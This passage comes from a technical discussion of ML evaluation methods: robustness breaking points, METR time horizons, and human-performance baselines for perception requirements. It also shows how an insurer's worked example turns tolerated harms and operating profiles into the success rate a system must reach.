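Here d is the lowest value, a is the highest, b controls the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. The curves fit all five data sets very closely. The table gives the results with noise in every numerical input. Levene and Harris calculated the robustness index in the last column from the fitted curves, and a higher index is better.

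| Data set | Noise at the knee | Error at the knee, relative to baseline | Noise at which error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.408 | 17.6 | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.260 | 6.8 | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.161 | 1.2 | not reached | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.187 | 2.8 | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The cancer deaths network predicts the US death rate from the calendar year, using data from 1990 to 2020. Its squared error doubles at a noise level of 0.055, which corresponds to a typical error of about half a year in the date. The knee is at 0.408, or nearly four years, where the squared error is almost 18 times the baseline. The typical prediction error would have grown from about 3 to about 13 deaths per 100,000 people. A user who relied on the knee would keep using the network at noise levels well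 above the one where most people would have stopped.

The knee is so late because of how it is calculated. Levene and Harris describe it as the point of maximum curvature before the steepest part of the curve. Their figures match the point where the slope increases fastest, which on any Gompertz curve is at

x = c − 0.962/b

At the knee, the curve has always completed 7.3% of its total rise. For cancer deaths, the fitted curve levels off at 242 times the baseline error, and 7.3% of 242 is about 18. The fitted error was only about 94 times the baseline at the strongest noise tested, so the position of the knee depends on an extrapolated ceiling.

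For breast cancer, the same formula puts the knee at a negative noise level, which the table lists as zero. The fitted error there is 0.9 times the baseline, although by definition it should be 1. A knee at zero would mean that this network tolerates no noise, even though its error doesn't double until the noise level reaches 0.303.

Based on the fitted results, Levene and Harris recommend the doubling rule for the first two data sets, where the network predicts a quantity, and the knee for the other three, where it predicts a class. They mostly choose whichever point comes first, which would be a defensible rule if they had stated it in advance. But they don't follow it consistently, since they recommend the knee for handwritten digits even though the error doubles first in three of the four noise settings they tested. Choosing a rule after seeing the curves allows the same kind of bias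 as choosing the required level afterwards.

The robustness index has a related problem. To compare data sets, it rescales every curve to rise from 0 to 1, then measures the share of the noise range over which one curve lies below another. Rescaling gives a rise to 242 times the baseline error the same height as a rise to twice the baseline error. The index therefore measures how late each curve completes its own rise, which is of little use to anyone affected by the errors. It ranks cancer deaths as the most robust data set and flu vaccination second, although their errors double soonest.

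### Effective context length

Evaluators also look for breaking points on curves that plot performance against something other than a perturbation, such as input length. A language model may stop using its input properly at lengths far below the token limit its developers advertise. Its effective context length is the longest input at which its score still meets a chosen pass mark.

*RULER* (2024) tested 17 models with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models had perfect scores on the usual "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find one planted fact in a long text, so no rule would find a breaking point on that curve. But when the tasks involved following a chain of references, combining information from many places or answering questions, almost all the models scored lower as the inputs grew. Common failures included being distracted by irrelevant material and simply copying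 from the text. A model's effective length therefore depends on the type of task.

Effective length also depends on whether the pass mark is absolute or relative. Suppose a model scores 80% at 4,000 tokens and declines slowly to 70% at 128,000. It fails at every length if the pass mark is 85%, but if the pass mark is 85% of its score at 4,000 tokens, which is 68%, its effective length is at least 128,000 tokens.

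### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts the difficulty of a task on the horizontal axis and measures it by how long a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, another S-shaped function, to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the curve can be written as

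P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k is the steepness. The 50% horizon is the midpoint of a psychometric function with guess and lapse rates of zero.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published by then, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The two models' curves therefore cross, and which model can handle longer tasks depends on how often it has to succeed.

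GPT-5, an earlier model, had a steeper curve than Claude Opus 4.5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had longer horizons at both levels. But if we extend the two fitted curves to a 90% success rate, GPT-5's horizon is about nine minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is about seven. At 99%, Claude Opus 4.5's would be about seven seconds.

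The last figure is unreliable because it comes from the shape of the formula, not from tests with seven-second tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would help with forecasting, but a company that needs 99% reliability today still wouldn't know which tasks it could hand over.

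An agent with a two-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify in advance the tasks on which it always succeeds could use it for some tasks much longer than its 80% horizon.

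### Newer horizons and the limits of the scale

METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure more recent models. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was already close to the limit of what it could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

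In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from the chart as about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes on the original tasks, though the change in tasks may explain some of the difference. The shortage of long tasks affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon, because four hours is well below 16 hours.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80%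 horizon of 27 minutes is also sensitive to small changes, because if a model succeeds about 80% of the time across the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes, a slight change in its success rate could move its breaking point from half an hour to a few minutes.

Uncertainty about the human times adds to this. METR generally averages the times of people who completed a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the longest task someone can safely give them.

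Results from everyday work at AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates from such data that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

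Part of the gap between minutes and hours probably comes from how task length is measured. METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the project may finish much sooner. The tasks also differ, since METR's have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. At OpenAI, success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company that applied a four-hour limit from METR's chart to its own work would be assuming that its tasks, its staff's working times and its definition of success matched METR's.

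## Human performance as the standard

Most limits used so far to find a breaking point were round numbers or came from the system's own baseline. Some researchers base the limit on human performance instead. They argue that if a change to an input doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the system's output. A driver looking through a frosty windscreen can still recognise a car, so software that replaces the driver should too.

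*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed this idea and tried it on an object detection system. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turned it into requirements that a program can check. This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who tested typing errors.

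The argument depends on three premises: the system will do a job that people do now, researchers can measure how much change people tolerate, and this tolerance shows how much change the job requires the system to handle.

### Human and machine curves on one plot

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues plotted the performance curves of people and image classifiers together. They altered photographs in twelve ways, such as blurring them or reducing the contrast. In 82,880 laboratory trials, people saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". Three classifiers chose from the same categories. People and classifiers did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with altered colours. People were more robust to all the other changes, including strong noise, under which one classifier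 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

Training a classifier on one kind of noise made it outperform people only on that kind. A classifier trained on "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they got different images wrong than people did. So even if a system's performance curve matches the human one, the system may not recognise everything a person can. If both get 90% of the images right, the 10% that the system gets wrong could all be images that people find easy.

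### From a hazard checklist to a tolerated range

Hu and colleagues (2022) chose their perturbations from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer vision hazards. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and dropped those that a change to a single image can't represent, such as faults in the algorithm or changes over time. A software library and ImageNet-C together offered 50 ways of altering an image, and 45 of them matched a hazard. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the camera's focus. Of the 45 matches, 31 could vary continuously, and the researchers kept one for each checklist entry, which left eight. This method gives a reason for including each perturbation but doesn't estimate how often it occurs on the road.

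They then needed a common scale for intensity. Software settings wouldn't do, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide it in a bright one. They used two existing measures of image quality. VSNR estimates whether people can see a change at all, and VIF estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. From these they defined visual change:

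visual change = 0, if people can't see the change or it improves the picture

visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

Two altered versions of the same car photograph had visual changes of 0.507 and 0.985. VIF works for noise, blur and changes in colour or brightness, but not for rotation or stretching, so the scale excludes those. This is a serious gap for current vision-language models, which Saxena and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to spatial changes.

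About 2,000 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each perturbation, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and had five people judge every picture, which produced 80,000 answers in total.

The researchers grouped the answers into intervals by amount of visual change and smoothed the results. They then looked for the amount of change at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range is everything up to that limit.

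They found a second limit in the same way, using how often people gave the same answer to the altered picture as to the original. People don't always give the same answer even to nearly identical pictures, so the baseline here was how often their answers matched on the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

Each limit leads to a requirement:

- **Keeping answers correct:** Up to the first limit, the system must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals.
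- **Keeping answers unchanged:** Up to the second limit, the system must repeat its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered pictures. This check doesn't need an answer key.

The table gives the limits for ImageNet photographs and for the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, on which the researchers tested four perturbations.

| Perturbation | ImageNet, correct | ImageNet, unchanged | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, unchanged |
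|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For frost on ImageNet photographs, a system must therefore stay as accurate as on clean pictures up to a visual change of 0.84, and keep its answers the same up to 0.91. The second limit can be higher because the two have different baselines.

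Some of the limits look uncertain. For contrast, people's answers supposedly began to change at 0.28 on sharp photographs but only at 0.86 on tiny, blurry ones. The paper's text also gives the ImageNet limits for brightness as 0.8 and 0.86. To check whether the limits depended on the choice of pictures, Hu and colleagues recalculated the human curves from random samples of 60% of the images and found no significant difference. This test is fairly weak because the samples overlap with the full set. The frost limits differ between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the researchers say a limit applies only to images like those used to measure it.

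### Results for 13 image classifiers

None of the 13 classifiers met either requirement with 95% confidence. On ImageNet photographs, their accuracy within the tolerated range was only 0.1 to 0.5 points below their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.8 to 8 points below.

The failures on ImageNet say little about the models, because the test was almost impossible to pass. A classifier passed if

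loss + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.61. With that standard error, it could have passed only by gaining a full point under noise, which was impossible because its clean accuracy was already 99.53%. A fairer test would set a small acceptable loss in advance and check whether the true loss is likely to be smaller.

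Hu and colleagues also report that checking for unchanged answers reveals problems that accuracy misses. In one of their examples, a classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for unchanged answers, with only 93.7% staying the same. That figure is doubtful. The classifier had two possible answers, so an answer could change only if it was wrong before or after compression. Its error rates were 0.6% and 3.4%, so at least 96% of its answers stayed the same if both measurements used the same pictures. The table may have swapped two models' figures.

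These classifiers are also old, and developers now train vision models on far more images. The limits are more useful than the model results because they describe human performance.

### Continuous corruption and newer models

Some of the same researchers extended the method to 14 perturbations and 7,718 participants. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured the curves from no visual change to the complete loss of visual information. ImageNet-C covers much less of this range and has almost no Gaussian noise below a visual change of 0.5. They compared each model with people using this index:

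HMRI = 1 − (area where the human curve is above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

An index of 1 means that the model is at least as good as people at every intensity. A lead at one intensity can't make up for a shortfall at another, as it could in a comparison of total areas. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.57 for frosted-glass blur, and 0.77 after further training on altered versions of about 12,000 images.

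Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range, but the best three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The largest remaining gaps between models and people were for blur. People did about equally well with four kinds of noise, while most models did better with uniform than with Gaussian noise at high intensities. One human curve could therefore be used for all four kinds, but evaluators would still have to test the system on each.

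*DecompoVision*, which the group presented at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023), extended the requirements to finding and outlining objects. An online supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, explains how the group sets the limit when a task has two measures. They estimate how much change people tolerate before precision (the share of detections that are right) drops and before recall (the share of objects found) drops, then use the smaller value.

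Newer models have done better against people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that images from the web already include blur, noise and JPEG damage, so doing well on these distortions no longer shows that a model trained on such images can cope with something new. The paper introduces six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures, and tests 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people in a laboratory, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with stronger models.

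### Whether the premises hold

People already do the job of driving, but the participants in these experiments weren't doing that job. A driver watches a moving scene, can look again and can slow down. Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fair to classifiers, which process a picture in a single pass. With longer to look, people would probably tolerate more change, which would make the requirement stricter. A company that wants to know what its software must handle should test people with the time and information they have when doing the job.

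Tolerance can be measured, but the result depends on the method, partly because a significance test can miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right. Their accuracy has to fall by about 3 points before the drop is significant if there are 250 answers in an interval, and by about 11 points if there are 25. A smaller experiment would therefore tend to find a wider tolerated range, and the system would have to meet a stricter standard.

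The choice of pictures also affects the comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, people's success rate dropped by 71 percentage points and the machines' by only 14. When a machine's failures determined the crops instead, the machine's success rate dropped more than people's. People and machines each seem to show a sharper drop on pictures selected at the point where they themselves fail.

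Researchers also disagree about whom to test. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues defended small laboratory studies because researchers can control the screen, the timing and participants' attention. Shen and colleagues preferred to test thousands of people online because they wanted to measure the average person's performance. Inattentive participants would lower the human scores, so inattention can't explain why Shen and colleagues found that people outperformed the models.

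Replacing the participants with AI models would be cheaper, but it doesn't work well yet. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, tested six models on comparing pictures for contrast, colourfulness and overall appeal. No model consistently matched people's judgements, and some models' answers were consistent across trials but still differed from people's. Agreement was generally better when the differences between pictures were large, but finding a tolerance limit requires detecting small ones.

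The third premise, that human tolerance shows what the task requires, is half right. If people can still recognise a car in a picture, the picture must contain enough information to do so, and a system's failure can't be blamed on a lack of it. But the information may still be there when people can't recognise the car. The three models that beat people under heavy noise were evidently using something in the picture that people couldn't.

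### When people are the wrong standard

People also fail when perturbations are intense. Li and colleagues set their strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing. The human standard requires nothing of a system at intensities beyond what people can handle, but that doesn't make the system safe to use in those conditions. Drivers slow down or stop when they can't see. A carmaker could require its software to do the same, or set a separate requirement for those conditions.

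Sometimes the human error rate is too high. If staff wrongly approve 6% of refund requests, a system that only matches them will make costly mistakes at the same rate, and will make more of them in total if it handles more requests. Matching people is a reasonable minimum when the alternative is to leave the job to them, but it doesn't make the error rate acceptable.

A company may also want a system because it can do better than people. Software that looks for missing people in aerial photographs is most valuable on the pictures where human searchers overlook someone, and testing only up to the human limit would leave out many of those pictures. In such cases, the range of perturbations tested should come from the conditions in which the company will use the software.

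With text, people may barely notice a change that matters a lot, such as one wrong digit in an order number. Requiring the system to keep its answer unchanged would penalise it for reading the number correctly. This requirement works better when someone replaces a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. The model receives different characters, but because the reader sees the same word, a different answer is clearly a fault.

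Text also has no established equivalent of the visual-change scale, and people may not agree on the answer even before anyone changes the wording. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) altered descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, or needed tests or other resources. They changed the patient's gender, made the language more hesitant or more colourful, or turned the description into a conversation or a summary. Their human "clinicians" were 36 medical students, whose agreement with each other was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is therefore hard to say what "a person's judgement" of a case would be.

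The paper reports that four language models, including GPT-4, were more sensitive than people to gender and style, while people were more sensitive to summaries and conversations. The first result is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured stability by mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to one version reduces uncertainty about the answer to the other. Mutual information is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same, as the models' answers often were. For example, a model that said yes to 2% of cases and never changed an answer would score 0.14 bits, while people who said yes to 40% of cases and changed 15% of their answers would score 0.37 bits and look more stable.

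The second result shows another difficulty. If people recommend different care after reading a summary, the principle no longer requires the system to give the same answer. But a summary can leave out or play down clinical details, so a different recommendation might be correct.

### A range without a success rate

Even where people are a good standard, the method doesn't determine how often a system has to be right. Suppose the staff at the company testing systems A and B answer the same 200 requests per tier. They get 94% right at tiers 0 to 3, 93% at tier 4 and 81% at tier 5. Only the drop at tier 5 is large enough to be significant, so the human-tolerated range extends to at least eight typing errors per 100 characters.

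System A gets 87.5% right on average over tiers 1 to 4, which is 8.5 points below its baseline. System B gets 89.5% right, 2.5 points below its baseline. Both fail the requirement to keep answers correct. A third system that got 60% right at every tier would meet it, setting aside the allowance for sampling error, because it would lose nothing. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which ResNet-50 satisfies the requirement by getting one of three original pictures right and a third of the brightened versions.

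The company could add a rule that the system must match its staff's 94% success rate. System A would then pass with one error per 100 characters but fail with two, when its rate is 93%, and System B would fail even on clean requests. But 94% is only the staff's current success rate, and whether it is good enough depends on what happens when a reply is wrong. The experiment also shows that staff can handle up to eight errors per 100 characters, which gives the company a good reason to test the systems up to that level.

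## From the risk of a failure to the success rate required

A company can calculate the success rate it needs once it has decided how much harm it will accept. A failure does harm only if nobody catches it in time and the mistake then has consequences. The expected number of harms in a year is therefore

harms = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure goes uncaught × chance that an uncaught failure does harm

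If we set the harms to the highest number the company will tolerate and solve for the failure rate, we get

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerated harms / (uses × chance uncaught × chance of harm)

The required level is one minus this rate.

Suppose the company that is testing systems A and B sells insurance and expects 100,000 requests a year. The table shows three ways the company might use a system, again with invented figures.

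| Use | Harms tolerated per year | Chance a failure goes uncaught | Chance an uncaught failure does harm | Highest acceptable failure rate | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering simple questions | 10,000 minor | 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Changing a customer's cover, with a reviewer | 1 serious | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| Changing a customer's cover, without a reviewer | 1 serious | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

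When the system answers simple questions, such as when an office opens, nobody checks the replies, and the company counts every wrong one as a minor harm. The company tolerates 10,000 minor harms per 100,000 requests, so the acceptable failure rate is 10%.

A wrong change to someone's cover can leave that person uninsured when their house floods. The company tolerates one such case a year and estimates that 1% of uncaught failures would lead to such a case. If a reviewer misses one failure in ten, the system may fail 1% of the time, because 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Without the reviewer, it may fail only 0.1% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues proposed that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy but gave no numbers, and this calculation is one way to supply them.

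### Estimating the inputs

The tolerated number of harms is a choice that can't be determined by testing the system. One reference point is the current error rate. The company's staff get about 94% of requests right, so they would make about 6,000 mistakes in 100,000 requests. By tolerating 10,000, the company would accept about 4,000 more errors than it would have with its staff. It might have good reasons, such as faster replies, but it should know that it is making this trade.

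The required success rate rises with the number of uses because the tolerated harm is a total. If the company's requests double to 200,000 a year and it still tolerates only one serious harm, the required rate with a reviewer rises from 99% to 99.5%. A system that met the requirement when the company introduced it can therefore fall short as use grows, even if its success rate stays the same.

The chance that an uncaught failure does harm is usually the hardest input to estimate, because a company with few serious cases has little data. If that chance were one in 20 instead of one in 100, the required success rate with a reviewer would be 99.8%. A company that doesn't know which figure is more accurate should use the more cautious one, or at least report both results.

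The company also has to estimate this chance among the failures that get past the reviewer, which may be more dangerous than failures in general. Suppose half of all failures are obvious, and the other half are plausible mistakes. The reviewer misses 1% of the obvious failures and 19% of the plausible ones. If missed, 0.1% of the obvious failures and 1.9% of the plausible ones would do harm. On average, the reviewer still misses 10% of failures and 1% of failures would do harm, as in the table. But nearly all the failures that get through are plausible mistakes, so about 1.8% of missed failures do harm. This raises the required level from 99% to 99.4%.

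Finally, the formula works with averages. A system that causes one serious harm a year on average will cause none in some years and several in others. If the harms are independent, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 26%. A company that wants to limit this chance to 5% has to aim for an average of about 0.36 harms a year, which raises the required success rate with the reviewer from 99% to about 99.6%.

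### Where systems A and B are acceptable

Simple questions require a 90% success rate, the same level used earlier as a failure criterion. System A is therefore acceptable through tier 2, with a reliability threshold of about 3.2 typing errors per 100 characters, and system B through tier 3, with a threshold of 4.

For changes to a customer's cover, neither system is acceptable at any tier, because both fail too many requests even without typing errors. A fails 4% of such requests, which would cause four serious harms a year with the reviewer and 40 without. B would cause eight with the reviewer and 80 without. Making either system more tolerant of typing errors would not solve this, because even a perfectly flat curve at 96% is below 99%.

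The company can also change the other factors in the formula. A reviewer who missed only one failure in 40 would make A acceptable on clean requests. So would a rule that customers must confirm each change in writing before it takes effect, if it prevented three quarters of the remaining harms. These measures may be cheaper than a better system, but each needs evidence that it works.

### The operating profile

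So far, the comparison has treated each tier separately. But the company's tolerated harm covers the whole year, and most customers don't make eight typing errors per 100 characters. To estimate the total number of failures, the company needs its operating profile. The overall success rate is then a weighted average:

overall success rate = w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + … + w₅p₅

Here w is the share of use at a tier and p is the system's success rate there. Suppose a sample of real messages gives the following shares.

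| Tier | Share of requests | A's failures per 100,000 requests | B's failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 15% | 750 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 8% | 560 | 720 |
| 3 | 4% | 480 | 400 |
| 4 | 2% | 520 | 300 |
| 5 | 1% | 490 | 300 |
| All | 100% | 5,600 | 8,520 |

A succeeds 94.4% of the time and B 91.5%, although B has the higher plain average over the six tiers. B is better at tiers 3 to 5, but only 7% of requests are in those tiers.

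Both systems now meet the 90% requirement for simple questions, even though A is below 90% at three of the six tiers. The weighted average is the right figure to compare with 90% if the company only wants to limit the total number of mistakes. But if it has promised every customer a certain quality of service, it has to look at each tier.

For decades, engineers have used operating profiles to assess ordinary software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They argue that a benchmark score can't support a claim about reliability when the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the users' mix. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It estimates a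 success rate for each subdomain, then combines the rates using weights that represent real use. The weights can be fixed numbers or, if future use is uncertain, probability distributions.

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the chance of no failures in the next n tasks:

R(n, π) = the probability that n tasks drawn from the operating profile π all succeed

For a single task, the chance of no mistakes is the overall success rate. For n independent tasks with a known success rate p, it is pⁿ, so system A has a 56% chance of handling ten requests in a row without a mistake. Unlike pass^k, which repeats the same task, this measure draws a new task each time.

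The method also allows for disagreement about what to assume before testing. A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, which describes the assessor's beliefs before testing, and different priors can produce different estimates. HIP-LLM therefore uses a range of priors and reports a range of results. In the paper's introductory example, a coin comes up heads three times in ten tosses. With one prior, the estimated chance of heads is 0.36. The paper reports estimates from 0.31 to 0.38 for a range of priors, but the most extreme of those priors give 0.29 and 0.43. The choice of prior therefore affects the estimate more than the paper reports, which is a reason to be cautious with small samples.

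The method assumes that success rates within a domain cluster around a common value, so when a subdomain has few results, it also uses results from the domain's other subdomains to estimate the success rate. This seems sensible for Python and C++. It would be riskier for perturbation tiers, where there is good reason to expect different success rates, because it would pull A's low estimate at tier 5 up towards the results at milder tiers. With 200 requests per tier the pull would probably be small, but with 20 it could hide part of the decline.

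HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks are independent, as when each one starts in a new chat. Long conversations and agents with memory violate this assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that engineers of industrial control software have a similar problem and often treat a whole sequence of related inputs as a single trial. The insurance company could do the same by counting each customer's conversation as one success or failure.

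### When the profile changes

An operating profile describes past use, so a change to the service can make it outdated. Suppose the company launches a phone app and many more customers start typing on small screens. If the shares at tiers 0 to 5 became 30, 20, 15, 15, 12 and 8%, A would get about 88% of requests right and B about 89%. B would now be slightly better, and neither would meet the 90% requirement, even though the systems had not changed.

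The system can cause such a shift too. Customers who learn that it handles careless messages well may write less carefully, and customers who get poor answers may go elsewhere. If those customers left, the profile would move towards clean requests, and the overall success rate would rise because the company had lost the customers it served worst.

For these reasons, the company should keep measuring the profile after launch. To do this, it only needs to know how many errors the requests contain, not whether each reply was right, so it can get an early warning from messages whose replies haven't been marked. It can also work out in advance how far the profile can move before the system's success rate falls below the required level.

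### Rare conditions with severe harm

Weighting by frequency is enough only if a failure is equally harmful at every intensity. Otherwise, the company has to calculate the harms at each tier and add them up:

harms = uses × the sum over all tiers of (share of use × failure rate × chance uncaught × chance of harm)

Suppose that messages at tier 5 often come from people hurrying to report a burst pipe or a car accident. Without a reviewer, an uncaught failure does serious harm 20% of the time at tier 5 and 1% of the time elsewhere. Under the original operating profile, A would cause about 51 serious harms a year at tiers 0 to 4 and 98 at tier 5, or 149 in total. B would cause about 82 and 60, or 142 in total. Tier 5 contains 1% of requests but accounts for about two thirds of A's serious harms. B is now slightly safer than A, despite making over 50% more mistakes.

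Both totals are far above the one serious harm that the company tolerates, so it shouldn't use either system this way. The more important lesson is that the company should keep tier 5 when it tests its next system. Hardly anyone writes such messages, but failures on them would account for most of the harm.

### Barring use above a stated intensity

The company can stop using a system at the tiers where it performs badly. If A handles only tiers 0 to 2, it gets 95.6% of those requests right. Sending the other 7,000 requests a year elsewhere removes 1,490 of A's failures, or about 21 per 100 requests removed. Choosing the same number of requests at random would remove fewer than six per 100.

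The people or systems that take over will also make mistakes. At the staff success rates from the earlier example, employees would fail about 570 of the 7,000 requests, for an overall success rate of 95.3%. If system B handled them instead, it would fail 1,000, and the overall rate would be 94.9%. Both arrangements are better than A alone, at 94.4%, but both fall well short of the 99% needed for changes to a customer's cover.

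A limit like this works only if the company can measure intensity as each message arrives. In a test, the evaluator knows how many errors a message contains because they added them. In real use, the company has to estimate the number, perhaps with a spelling checker that may mistake surnames and product codes for errors. The test of the limit should use the same estimation method, since some badly damaged messages will be accepted.

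Many perturbations can't be counted. For example, a message may look normal even though the customer has left out an important fact. The company could instead limit the types of request the system handles, or have a person take over when the system's confidence is low.

### Testing the system together with its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, take this last approach. READY, their method for deciding whether an agent is fit for use, evaluates the agent and its human reviewers together. The agent states how confident it is in each result. Results above a chosen confidence go through without a check, and a person handles the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

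R = c × a + (1 − c) × aₕ

Here c is the share of cases that nobody reviews, a is the success rate on those cases, and aₕ is the success rate on the cases that go to a person. The same formula applies to the arrangement above, where typing errors rather than confidence determine which messages go to a person. There c is 93%, a is 95.6% and aₕ is 91.9%, which gives an overall success rate of 95.3%. The employees' success rate is lower than their usual 94% because they get the hardest messages. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' average success rate may be too optimistic for cases selected for review.

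READY tested 16 agents on 750 cases in which an agent had to answer a question about a patient's medical records, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. A company comparing only the accuracy scores would have missed this large difference in labour costs. The 76% target illustrates the method and is not a recommendation for clinical use, since up to 24% of the final answers could still be wrong. READY takes the target as given, so a company would need something like the harm calculation to choose one.

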